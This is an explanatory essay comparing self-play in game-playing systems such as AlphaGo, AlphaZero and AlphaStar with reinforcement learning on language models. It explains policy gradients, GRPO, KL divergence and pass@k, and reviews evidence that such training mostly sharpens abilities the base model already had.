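# Why self-play in games surpassed its starting policy while reinforcement learning on language models mostly sharpens

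## Policies, rewards and self-play: the terms of the comparison

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts and receives a score, and a training algorithm then adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more frequent. In 2016 and 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind used it to build programs that beat a leading Go professional and the strongest conventional software at chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Those programs learned largely by playing against themselves, which is called self-play. More recently, AI developers have applied reinforcement learning to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mainly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

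Self-play in games and reinforcement learning on language models both raised scores, but apparently for different reasons. The game programs ended far stronger than they began. According to several studies, the language models mostly became more reliable at problems they could already solve given many attempts. Researchers call this effect sharpening and measure it with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The two lines of work share a vocabulary and much of their mathematics, so they can be compared.

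### One Go move and one sentence of mathematics

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Suppose a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters) chooses Black's next move. Given the position, it outputs a probability for every legal move, say 0.45 for blocking White on the left, 0.30 for blocking on the right, and small amounts for about two hundred other points. The program draws one move from this distribution and plays it. A policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to the next action in a given situation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper on DeepMind's program AlphaGo, writes the policy as p(a|s), the probability of action a in state s.

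Suppose someone asks a language model for the sum of the first ten odd numbers, and the model has so far written "The sum of the first n odd numbers is". Its network gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), perhaps 0.85 for "n" and 0.05 for "equal". The program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The finished sentence, "The sum of the first n odd numbers is n², so the answer is 100", takes about twenty draws. A language model is therefore a policy in the same sense as in Go, with each token corresponding to a move and each sentence to a run of moves.

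| | Go | Maths answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy takes in | the stones on the board | the question and the text so far |
| One action | one stone | one token |
| Between one action and the next | the opponent moves | nothing; the model continues its own text |
| One rollout | a game played to the end | one full answer |
| Reward | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | 1 for a correct final answer, 0 otherwise |

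A rollout is one complete attempt. Go programmers have also used the word more narrowly. DeepMind (2017), describing the later program AlphaGo Zero, uses it for the fast, random games that other programs play to predict who will win from a position. The wider sense fits both games and language models.

The reward is the number a rollout receives. In AlphaGo it is zero at every step before the last, and a maths answer likewise receives a single reward only when it is complete. The reward does not show which move won the game or which line of the working was wrong.

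### The objective and the policy gradient

Training aims at the highest average reward. For language models Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the objective as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r\,]\Big]$$

Here π_θ is the policy with parameters θ, x is a question from the training set D, y is an answer the policy samples for x, r is the reward for that answer, and E is an average. For Go, x is the empty board, y is a whole game, and the average also runs over the opponent's moves.

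Nobody can compute this average exactly, because the possible answers and games are far too many. Training algorithms estimate it from samples. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to do so with a family of algorithms that he named REINFORCE, which move the parameters, on average, in the direction in which expected reward rises. The resulting update is the policy gradient:

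$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;A\,\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The sum runs over the steps t of one rollout, where s is the state and a is the action at that step. The term after the sum sign is the change in parameters that would make the sampled action more probable. A is the score of the rollout. The update raises the probability of the sampled actions when A is positive and lowers it when A is negative. For AlphaGo's policy network, A was the result of the game, +1 or −1.

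The rule pushes up the probability of every move in a won game equally, blunders included, and pushes down the probability of every move in a lost game, however good the move was. These errors cancel only over many games, because good moves appear more often in wins than in losses. The sum includes only actions that the policy took. The probability of a move the policy never played can still change, because probabilities must add up to one and all positions share the same parameters, but no reward directly guides that change.

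### Where the score comes from

Self-play is training in which the current policy plays against itself or an earlier version of itself. The rules determine the winner of each game, the algorithm updates the policy from the result, and the updated policy plays the next games. Go suits self-play because it is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and because a program can work out the winner without human judgement. The score in a game depends on the opponent, and in self-play the opponent gets stronger as the policy does.

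DeepMind's programs differed in which version they used as the opponent in self-play. AlphaGo played against a randomly chosen earlier version, to keep the policy from overfitting to its current self. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best version so far, and replaced that version only when a newer one won 55% of the games between them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, the successor that also plays chess and shogi. AlphaZero dropped that contest and used the latest parameters for both sides. It also scored a draw as 0.

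Self-play and the policy gradient are separate techniques. AlphaGo's policy network learned from both. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero kept self-play but dropped the policy gradient. Before each move, they use Monte Carlo tree search to look ahead through possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network to match the move probabilities the search produces and to predict the winner. Most reinforcement learning on language models uses the policy gradient and has no opponent.

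For language models, a checking program usually takes the place of the opponent. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the policy samples several answers to a question. A program called the verifier compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs submitted code against tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The algorithm then updates the policy. Some developers add a small reward for correct formatting. Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* contrasts this with the older method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second neural network trained to model human preferences supplies the score. A verifier needs less computation and is less noisy, but in mathematics it still gives a 1 to an answer with faulty working if the final number is correct.

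A reward of 0 or 1 needs one more step before it goes into the policy gradient. With A equal to the raw reward, a failed answer would contribute nothing, since zero times any direction is zero. Algorithms therefore use the advantage, which Raschka gives in simplified form as the actual reward minus the expected reward. The question is where the expectation comes from. The long-standing method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network, about as large as the policy, to predict it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model and later used for its reasoning model R1, does without that network. It samples a group of G answers to the same question and scores each one against its group:

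$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Take eight answers of which two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. In general, if a fraction p of the group is correct, a correct answer gets the square root of (1−p)/p and a wrong one minus the square root of p/(1−p). Rare successes thus count for a lot: a single correct answer among 64 gets about +7.9. If all the answers fail, or all succeed, every numerator is zero and the question teaches the policy nothing. (The standard deviation is zero as well, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes the small constant that keeps the division defined.)

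*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025) gives a reason besides saving compute for dropping PPO's extra network. Long answers often revise or contradict their earlier lines, so it is hard to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer. GRPO keeps PPO's cap on the size of each update. In Raschka's worked example of that cap, a good answer earns no further credit once its new probability exceeds 1.2 times the old one.

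### Three kinds of starting policy

The starting policy is the policy a system has when reinforcement learning begins. It may be random, trained to imitate humans at the task, or trained on general text.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero began with random parameters and the rules their programmers supplied, so their first games consisted of more or less arbitrary legal moves. AlphaZero used the same design to learn Go, chess and shogi, but it trained a separate network from scratch for each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

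The 2016 version of AlphaGo began by imitating human players. Its designers trained a network on 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, where people play online, to raise the log-probability of the move the human chose in each position. This is the policy-gradient formula with the human's move in place of the move sampled from the policy, and with the weight A always equal to 1. Reinforcement learning then started from a copy of that network. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that even reliable expert data may limit the performance of systems trained on it, whereas a system that learns from its own games can in principle surpass human players.

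Language models begin with pretraining, which is also imitation, but on a much wider range of material. At each point in a text, training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. The DeepSeek-AI Team reports that the model behind R1 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and that the data for its base version came only from web pages and e-books. The result is a policy for continuing documents, not for answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a purely pretrained model. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, and other fragments of the kind found on web pages.

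Those trillions of tokens include many worked solutions to mathematical and programming problems. The DeepSeek-AI Team say this exposure lets the pretrained model generate plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning can pick out and strengthen the good ones. On that account, a language model already has much of the relevant skill when reinforcement learning begins, but uses it unreliably. In this respect it is much more like the AlphaGo of 2016 than like AlphaZero, so AlphaGo is probably the fairer comparison.

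The base model is the language model that serves as the starting policy. Yue and colleagues use purely pretrained models as the base in mathematics. For code and for problems with images, they use models already trained on instructions and responses, because reinforcement learning straight from a pretrained model tends to be unstable there. The choice of base model therefore affects how informative it is to claim that a model has or has not gone beyond its base.

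### How far a policy has moved

To say that training took a policy a long or a short way from its start, one needs a measure of difference between two sets of probabilities. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Suppose a model can give only two answers to the question about odd numbers, 100 and 90. The base model Q gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy P assigns a probability of 0.9 to 100 and 0.1 to 90. The divergence of P from Q is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16, or about 0.37. It is zero only when the two policies agree. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

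If the base model instead gives the correct answer a probability of one in a thousand, raising it to 0.9 produces a divergence of about 5.9, sixteen times as much for the same final reliability. If the starting probability were zero, the divergence would be infinite. Many recipes for training language models subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward or the objective. This penalty, called KL regularization, keeps the policy near a chosen reference policy.

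Why did self-play lead game programs to play in ways that their starting policies could not in the same number of attempts, while reinforcement learning on language models has mostly increased the frequency of answers the base model already gave? Which difference between the two kinds of training explains this: the search, the KL penalty, the size of the output space, the reward and the lack of an opponent, or the amount of computation?

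## What game-playing systems did to their starting policies

The claim that a game program surpassed its starting policy can mean that the trained policy scores higher on average and so wins more games, that it succeeds where the starting policy fails even when both get the same number of attempts, or that it plays better than the best humans. Only the second meaning distinguishes a new ability from an old one made reliable. A higher average could come from either, and beating a human champion does not show how well the program played before training.

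### Counting attempts in a game

Pass@k has a rough counterpart in games. The opponent takes the place of the maths problem, and one game takes the place of one sampled answer. If a policy wins each game against some opponent with probability p, its chance of winning at least one of k games is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose training raises p, the probability of beating a given opponent, from 0.2 to 0.6. The average win rate triples, but the starting policy already had about a 99% chance of winning at least one of twenty games, so training only made an existing ability more reliable. If p instead rises from 0.0001 to 0.5, the trained policy has, for practical purposes, a new ability, because the starting policy had only about a 1% chance of winning any of a hundred games and the trained policy is almost certain to win at least one.

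The best-known game systems do not all pass the same tests:

| System | Starting policy | Higher average score | Wins where the start fails, at equal attempts | Better than the best humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's policy network alone (2016) | imitation of strong amateurs | yes | not shown | no evidence |
| AlphaGo with search (2015–2017 versions) | imitation of strong amateurs | yes, but the designers also added search | yes, with the same qualification | yes, by January 2017 |
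| AlphaGo Zero | random | yes | yes, easily | yes |
| AlphaZero | random | yes | yes, easily | yes, judged by matches against other programs |
| OpenAI Five | random | yes | yes, easily | yes, under restricted rules |
| AlphaStar | imitation of human players | yes | yes, by a rating model | no |

### AlphaGo's policy before and after self-play

AlphaGo's starting policy imitated strong amateurs well. It was trained on 30 million positions from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS server, the upper amateur grades. On positions held back from training, the network's top choice matched the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another research group.

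Silver and colleagues then trained a copy of this network by self-play for one day. With no search on either side, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. That is a gap of about 240 points on the Elo scale, which converts rating differences into expected win rates. The AlphaGo paper equates 230 points with roughly one amateur rank, so the day of self-play raised the policy by about one rank.

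The same policy, again without search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulated games before each move. An earlier imitation-trained network, built by four of the same researchers, had won 11%. AlphaGo's own imitating policy is a more informative comparison. Playing alone, it won 55% of its games against Pachi in the paper's tournament (95% interval 47 to 62%), with Pachi set to 400,000 simulations per move. The two tests had different settings, but if anything the imitating policy faced the harder one.

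Self-play raised the win rate against Pachi from something like 55% to 85%. That is a large gain in average score, but it fails the test of equal attempts, because a policy that wins 55% of its games will almost always win at least one in ten. The starting policy would also have had a good chance of beating its improved copy, since a 20% win rate gives about an 89% chance of at least one win in ten games. The published results include no opponent that the self-play policy could beat and the starting policy could not. Longer training might have produced one, but judging from that single day of training, AlphaGo's policy gradient had much the same effect on its starting policy as RLVR seems to have on language models.

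AlphaGo's victories over professionals came from the full program, which added tree search and a value network that estimates who will win from a position. The imitating policy alone had an Elo rating of 1,517, while the single-machine version of AlphaGo, built around that same policy, was rated 2,890. The other components added about 1,370 points without any change to the policy.

A larger version spread over many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games in October 2015, but lost two of five informal games played at a faster pace. Later versions were stronger. According to the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016, and AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. Master's training also began with human games. AlphaGo thus surpassed the best humans despite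 starting by imitating human play, at least after its designers had put search into both play and training.

### Why the weaker policy guided the search better

AlphaGo's tree search uses the policy to choose which moves to examine. Each move gets a bonus proportional to P/(1+N), where P is the policy's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Before the search has tried either move, one with a probability of 0.2 gets two hundred times the bonus of one with a probability of 0.001. The search therefore seldom examines moves to which the policy assigns a very low probability, even if they are good.

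The imitating policy did better in this role than the self-play policy, even though the self-play policy won more than four in five games between them. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because "humans select a diverse beam of promising moves ..."

The paper introduces that explanation with "presumably", gives no win rate for the comparison, and does not measure how diverse either policy was, but it is still a reasonable guess. Speed matters a great deal inside a search. In another experiment, a larger version of the imitating network won 69% of games against the standard one when both played alone, but only 5% when each guided a search, because it took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5. But speed cannot explain the difference between the imitating and self-play policies, which had the same structure and so ran at the same speed. The difference must therefore come from the probabilities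 they gave to moves. The imitating policy was also used for variety when generating games to train the value network. It chose the opening moves, one move was then played at random, and the self-play policy finished the game.

Self-play did improve AlphaGo's estimates of who was winning. A value network trained on games by the self-play policy worked better inside the program than one trained on games by the imitating policy. But the same training apparently reduced the number of moves the policy would consider, making this an early case, in a game, of reinforcement learning increasing accuracy while reducing variety.

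AlphaZero's policy also narrowed, even as its play improved enormously. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* measures the entropy of its first move in chess, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many moves and low when it favours a few. At the start of training the entropy was 4.32 bits, the value for a uniform choice among the 20 legal first moves. After a million training steps it had fallen to an average of 2.86 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about seven moves. In human play, the entropy rose from 0.33 bits in games recorded between 1400 and 1800 to 1.87 bits in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century.

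A loss of variety therefore doesn't prove that a policy has failed to surpass its starting point. Whether the loss matters probably depends on what the policy drops. Most of a random chess player's moves are bad, so a policy that starts from random play can drop many of them without losing anything useful, while one that starts from an expert's shortlist risks dropping good moves.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: random starts

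AlphaGo Zero started from random play and was stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match against Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had beaten the leading professionals 60–0, so this is strong but indirect evidence that AlphaGo Zero plays better than any human.

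Silver and colleagues compared a random start with a human one. They trained a second network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves in the KGS games, then attached the same kind of search to it. The player trained on human games was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours and ended much stronger. This comparison is cleaner than the match against Master, which also differed from AlphaGo Zero in using partly hand-built inputs and fast simulated games.

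On a set of professional games, the self-taught network's top choice matched the professional's move 49.0% of the time, against 54.3% for the human-trained network, so its greater strength did not come from better imitation. It predicted the winners of those games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207 in the paper's results table, although a sentence in the text reverses the two figures. "Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" suggests that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy different in kind from human play. Because the human-trained network got no self-play afterwards, the comparison shows that self-play from nothing beat imitation alone, but not how imitation followed by the same self-play would have done.

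AlphaGo Zero's games show how its play departed from human play. After three hours it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it was using basic ideas of influence and territory. It also independently discovered a number of joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals have worked out over generations. At 47 hours its most frequent corner sequence was the 3-3 invasion, which is common in professional play. Later in training it came to favour a variation that professionals had not known. It did not grasp ladders, a type of capturing sequence that human players learn among their first lessons, until much later in training.

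Much of AlphaGo Zero's skill came from search. Its network, playing its most probable move with no lookahead, had a rating of 3,055, against 5,185 for the full program. Fan Hui, a professional, was rated 2,908 on the same scale, which was tied to the 2016 tournament. The network alone was therefore roughly as strong as a professional, but nobody showed that it was better than the best humans. It was also about 1,540 points above AlphaGo's imitation policy without search, a gap at which the weaker player would win about one game in 7,000. Not all of that gap came from self-play, since in a separate test the newer network design alone added about 1,200 points when used with search.

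Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero in matches of 100 games at one minute per move:

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

These matches involved no human players. The claim that AlphaZero is better than the best humans rests on the strength of its opponents. Shogi programs of Elmo's generation had recently begun to defeat human champions, and a chess computer beat the human world champion in 1997. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* makes the same argument about chess, where engines have played above human level since the matches between Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov. AlphaZero's contribution was to reach that level without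 human knowledge of the game beyond its rules.

AlphaZero also rediscovered common human chess openings. Silver and colleagues took the twelve openings that humans had played most often in an online database, each more than 100,000 times, and found that AlphaZero had played every one frequently at some point in its training. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish convincingly in further 100-game matches started from each of these openings.

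### OpenAI Five, and why a random start is a weak comparison

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players each control a character and try to destroy the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a policy that OpenAI trained by self-play using PPO, with no tree search. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

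OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, or 99.4%. The human side abandoned 3,140 of those games, some before play had properly begun, but the win rate without them is still about 99%. However, the system was better than the world champions at a restricted version of Dota 2. It could handle only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and none of the items that let a player control several units at once, and hand-written scripts made some decisions, such as the order of purchases.

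OpenAI Five trained for ten months while its developers changed the game version and the network, carrying the existing policy over each time. The team then trained a new policy from scratch under the final settings, using about a fifth of the computation, and it won more than 98% of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues conclude that the original policy had levelled off below what a fresh start could reach. This suggests that an inherited policy can hold training back, although the fresh run also benefited from what the team had learned about training over those ten months.

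AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and OpenAI Five easily pass the test of equal attempts against their own starting policies, but this is a weak result. A random starting policy loses to any competent opponent practically every time, however many games it gets, so almost any policy that learns to play at all will succeed where it fails. OpenAI Five's ratings show how easy early progress is. On its scale a random agent scores 0, and a difference of about 8.3 points means an 80% win rate. The system reached 200 early in training, a climb of about 24 such steps. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes this partly to the scale being exponential and partly to bad agents being easier to learn to beat consistently.

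Reinforcement learning has to improve a language model that is already competent, so the closer comparisons are AlphaGo and AlphaStar, which started from policies trained to imitate people.

### AlphaStar: from a human start

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which each player builds an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. Each player commands one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies. DeepMind's AlphaStar used a separate policy for each race and no search. This makes the comparison before and after self-play cleaner than AlphaGo's, because the same network design chose the moves both times, without added lookahead.

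As Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain, the imitating policies learned from 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22%, and then from 16,000 wins at ratings above 6,200. Reinforcement learning followed for 44 days against a varied pool of opponents, with a penalty for departing from the imitating policy. The team tested the policies in anonymous games on Battle.net, the game's official online service, which assigns every player a rating:

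| Race | Rating after imitation | Rating after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 |
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 |

The imitating policies averaged 3,699, above 84% of human players. The final ones were above 99.8%, at the level that the game calls Grandmaster.

Ratings can also give an estimate for the test of equal attempts. The rating system's formula, in the simplified form that Vinyals and colleagues use, puts the probability of beating an opponent at

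$$P(\text{win})\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{r-r_{\text{opp}}}{568}\right)$$

where r is the player's rating, r_opp is the opponent's, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take Terran, the race with the smallest gain, and an opponent rated 6,048. The final policy wins half its games. The imitating policy, 2,101 points lower, wins about one in 9,000, and in a hundred games it has about a 1% chance of a single win. For the other two races the odds are longer. A gap that wide stretches the formula, and the ratings after imitation rest on only 30 games per race, so the exact odds deserve little trust. The conclusion does not depend on them. Players at that level were out of the imitating policy's reach at any realistic number of attempts, and the trained policy beat them regularly.

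AlphaStar did not become better than the best humans. The same method gave a rating of 6,334 to Dario Wünsch, a professional who plays as TLO and worked on the project, which is a little above AlphaStar's best race and 500 points above its worst. In December 2018, an earlier version had won all ten games of two series against Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz Komincz. But that version had looser limits on how often it could act and did not have to view the map through a camera, and Wünsch was not playing his usual race. The Battle.net games were also anonymous, so opponents had little chance to study and exploit AlphaStar's habits. In *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's own account, Komincz says he can still spot some of its weaknesses.

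Starting from a random policy was not a workable alternative in StarCraft either. In a reduced experiment on one map, Vinyals and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without human data reached 149 Elo points, while the imitating policy reached 936 without any reinforcement learning. DeepMind also reports that plain reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of strategies a policy uses in StarCraft. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, so the policy practises those and abandons the rest, which then look even worse for lack of practice.

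AlphaStar seems to have done more than recover a standard of play already present in its data. Imitation alone fell more than 2,000 points short of its final ratings, a large gap to attribute to inconsistent play, and Diego Schwimer, another professional whom DeepMind quotes, describes "strategies and a style that are entirely its own". There is some support for the opposing view, since the final ratings, 5,835 to 6,275, lie close to the 6,200 threshold of the games used in the last stage of imitation. Imitation may have captured what strong players do, with practice adding only their consistency. That would be close to the DeepSeek-AI Team's account of what pretraining and reinforcement learning each contribute to R1.

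In the AlphaGo line, self-play did more than sharpen the starting policy. The human data came from amateurs, but Master, which started from such data, won all 60 of its games against the strongest professionals.

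## What sharpening is and how it is measured in language models

AlphaGo's single day of self-play mostly made its policy more reliable against opponents it could already beat. Researchers have looked for the same effect much more closely in language models, by giving a model hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem before and after reinforcement learning and comparing the sets of problems it solves.

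### Sharpening, surpassing and forgetting

Reinforcement learning sharpens a policy when it moves probability onto successful outputs that the starting policy already produced within a feasible number of samples. The trained policy surpasses the starting policy when it succeeds at tasks the starting policy failed with the same number of attempts. Both definitions limit the number of attempts because a language model gives every token a probability above zero and could in principle write any finite text. Yue and colleagues note that even drawing tokens uniformly at random would produce the right answer, given an astronomical number of attempts. Any claim about what a base model can do therefore needs a stated number of attempts.

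Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves each 5% of the time. After training, the model solves problem A 90% of the time and never solves problem B.

| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.9% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| Trained model, if training had only sharpened | 90% | 90% | 90% | 100% |

The base model solves problems A and B on 5% of attempts each, so its chance of solving a given one at least once in 128 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or about 99.9%. The trained model solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Averaged over the two problems, it scores nine times as high as the base model with one attempt and about half as high with 128, and the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts. Training sharpened the model on A, which the base model could already solve given enough attempts,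 and made it forget B, so the trained model did not surpass the base model on either problem.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Invisible Leash?* that an idealized form of sharpening cannot lower pass@k for any k. Their update multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor and scales down the wrong ones. If a trained model scores below its base at large k, and the difference is more than noise, training must have done damage that sharpening doesn't explain. This is probably because the model uses the same parameters for all problems, so an update that helps on one problem can hurt on another.

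*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses "sharpening" in a different sense, for training in which the model acts as its own verifier. Training concentrates probability on the answers the model rates highly, with no outside check on whether they are right. In RLVR, a separate program supplies the reward, so the training signal contains information that the model may lack.

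### How researchers estimate pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to sample k answers per problem and count the problems with at least one success. This is noisy, because each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1. Researchers usually draw a larger number of samples n, count the correct ones c, and compute for each problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass@k is one minus the probability that k answers, picked at random without repeats from the n sampled for a problem, are all wrong. With 16 samples of which 2 are correct, pass@4 is 1 − 1001/1820, or 45%. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

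When k equals n, this estimator gives 1 if any sample was correct and 0 otherwise, so it is about as noisy as the simple count. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, 128 for some benchmarks and 1,024 for others, so the last point on each curve has this problem. Their AIME24 benchmark consists of the 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, so a single problem moves the score by 3.3 points. Small gaps at the right-hand end of such curves therefore mean very little.

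A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it, but too rarely for the attempts to show it. Wu and colleagues calculate that zero successes in 8,192 attempts shows only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 0.037%, or one in 2,700.

### What happens as the number of attempts grows

Yue and colleagues compare models on three kinds of task. The models come mainly from Alibaba's Qwen family, and B stands for billions of parameters.

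| Task | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B; Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B; Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME24, AMC23 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The mathematics and programming experiments mostly used trained models that other groups had released. The base and trained versions of each model used the same prompt, with no worked examples, and the same sampling settings. Across tasks, the trained model did better with one attempt, but the base model's success rate rose faster with more attempts. Somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts, the base model caught up and usually passed the trained one. On Minerva, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Oat-Zero 7B and DAPO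 32B, two models known for strong AIME results, were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME24 with one attempt but fell behind with more attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves, so one model can be followed over time. They used GRPO on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection, kept 821 others as a test set, and also tested on MATH500, which was outside the training data. Each cell below gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in per cent.

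| Training steps | Training problems | Test problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

On the training problems, pass@1 more than quadrupled while pass@256 fell by 2.9 points. On the test problems, pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on the test problems, so the model was probably learning the training problems more than it was learning mathematics.

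The early jump on MATH500, from 34.5% to 74.4%, seems too large to be a gain in mathematical skill. Yue and colleagues mention that base models without worked examples often give badly formatted or nonsensical responses. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes most of the gain from short training to formatting, with a modest improvement in reasoning when training continues. It also reports that reinforcement learning on a 1.5B model turned 29 GSM8K problems from wrong to right, and that the base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

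At large k, the differences between trained models and their base model are often small. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO) on the same problems. The GRPO figures match those for step 150 in the table, so the checkpoints seem to be fairly early ones. On the test problems, pass@1 more than doubled, while pass@256 hardly changed. It ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model, and three of the six algorithms ended slightly above the base model. On MATH500, all six ended above it, by 0.2 to 1.2 points, or one to six problems. These results don't support a claim that reinforcement learning always reduces the range of problems a model can solve.

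None of the six algorithms came close to sharpening the model fully. If the trained model could solve in one attempt every problem that the base model could solve in 256, pass@1 on the test problems would have been about 69%, but the best algorithm reached 28.1%.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same pattern in newer models. They trained Qwen3 4B and 8B with GRPO and tested them on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 512 samples per problem:

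| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 |

The trained models kept their lead for many more attempts than the two-problem example might suggest, but it was gone by 256 attempts. Zhang and colleagues also report that the 4B base model's pass@1 varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, so the 0.2-point gap at pass@256 is a tie.

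### Which problems the models gain and lose

A model's average score can stay level while the problems it solves change, so it helps to compare the sets of solved problems. Yue and colleagues did this for a 7B model on AIME24. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a range of about fifty LiveCodeBench programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the base model had also solved.

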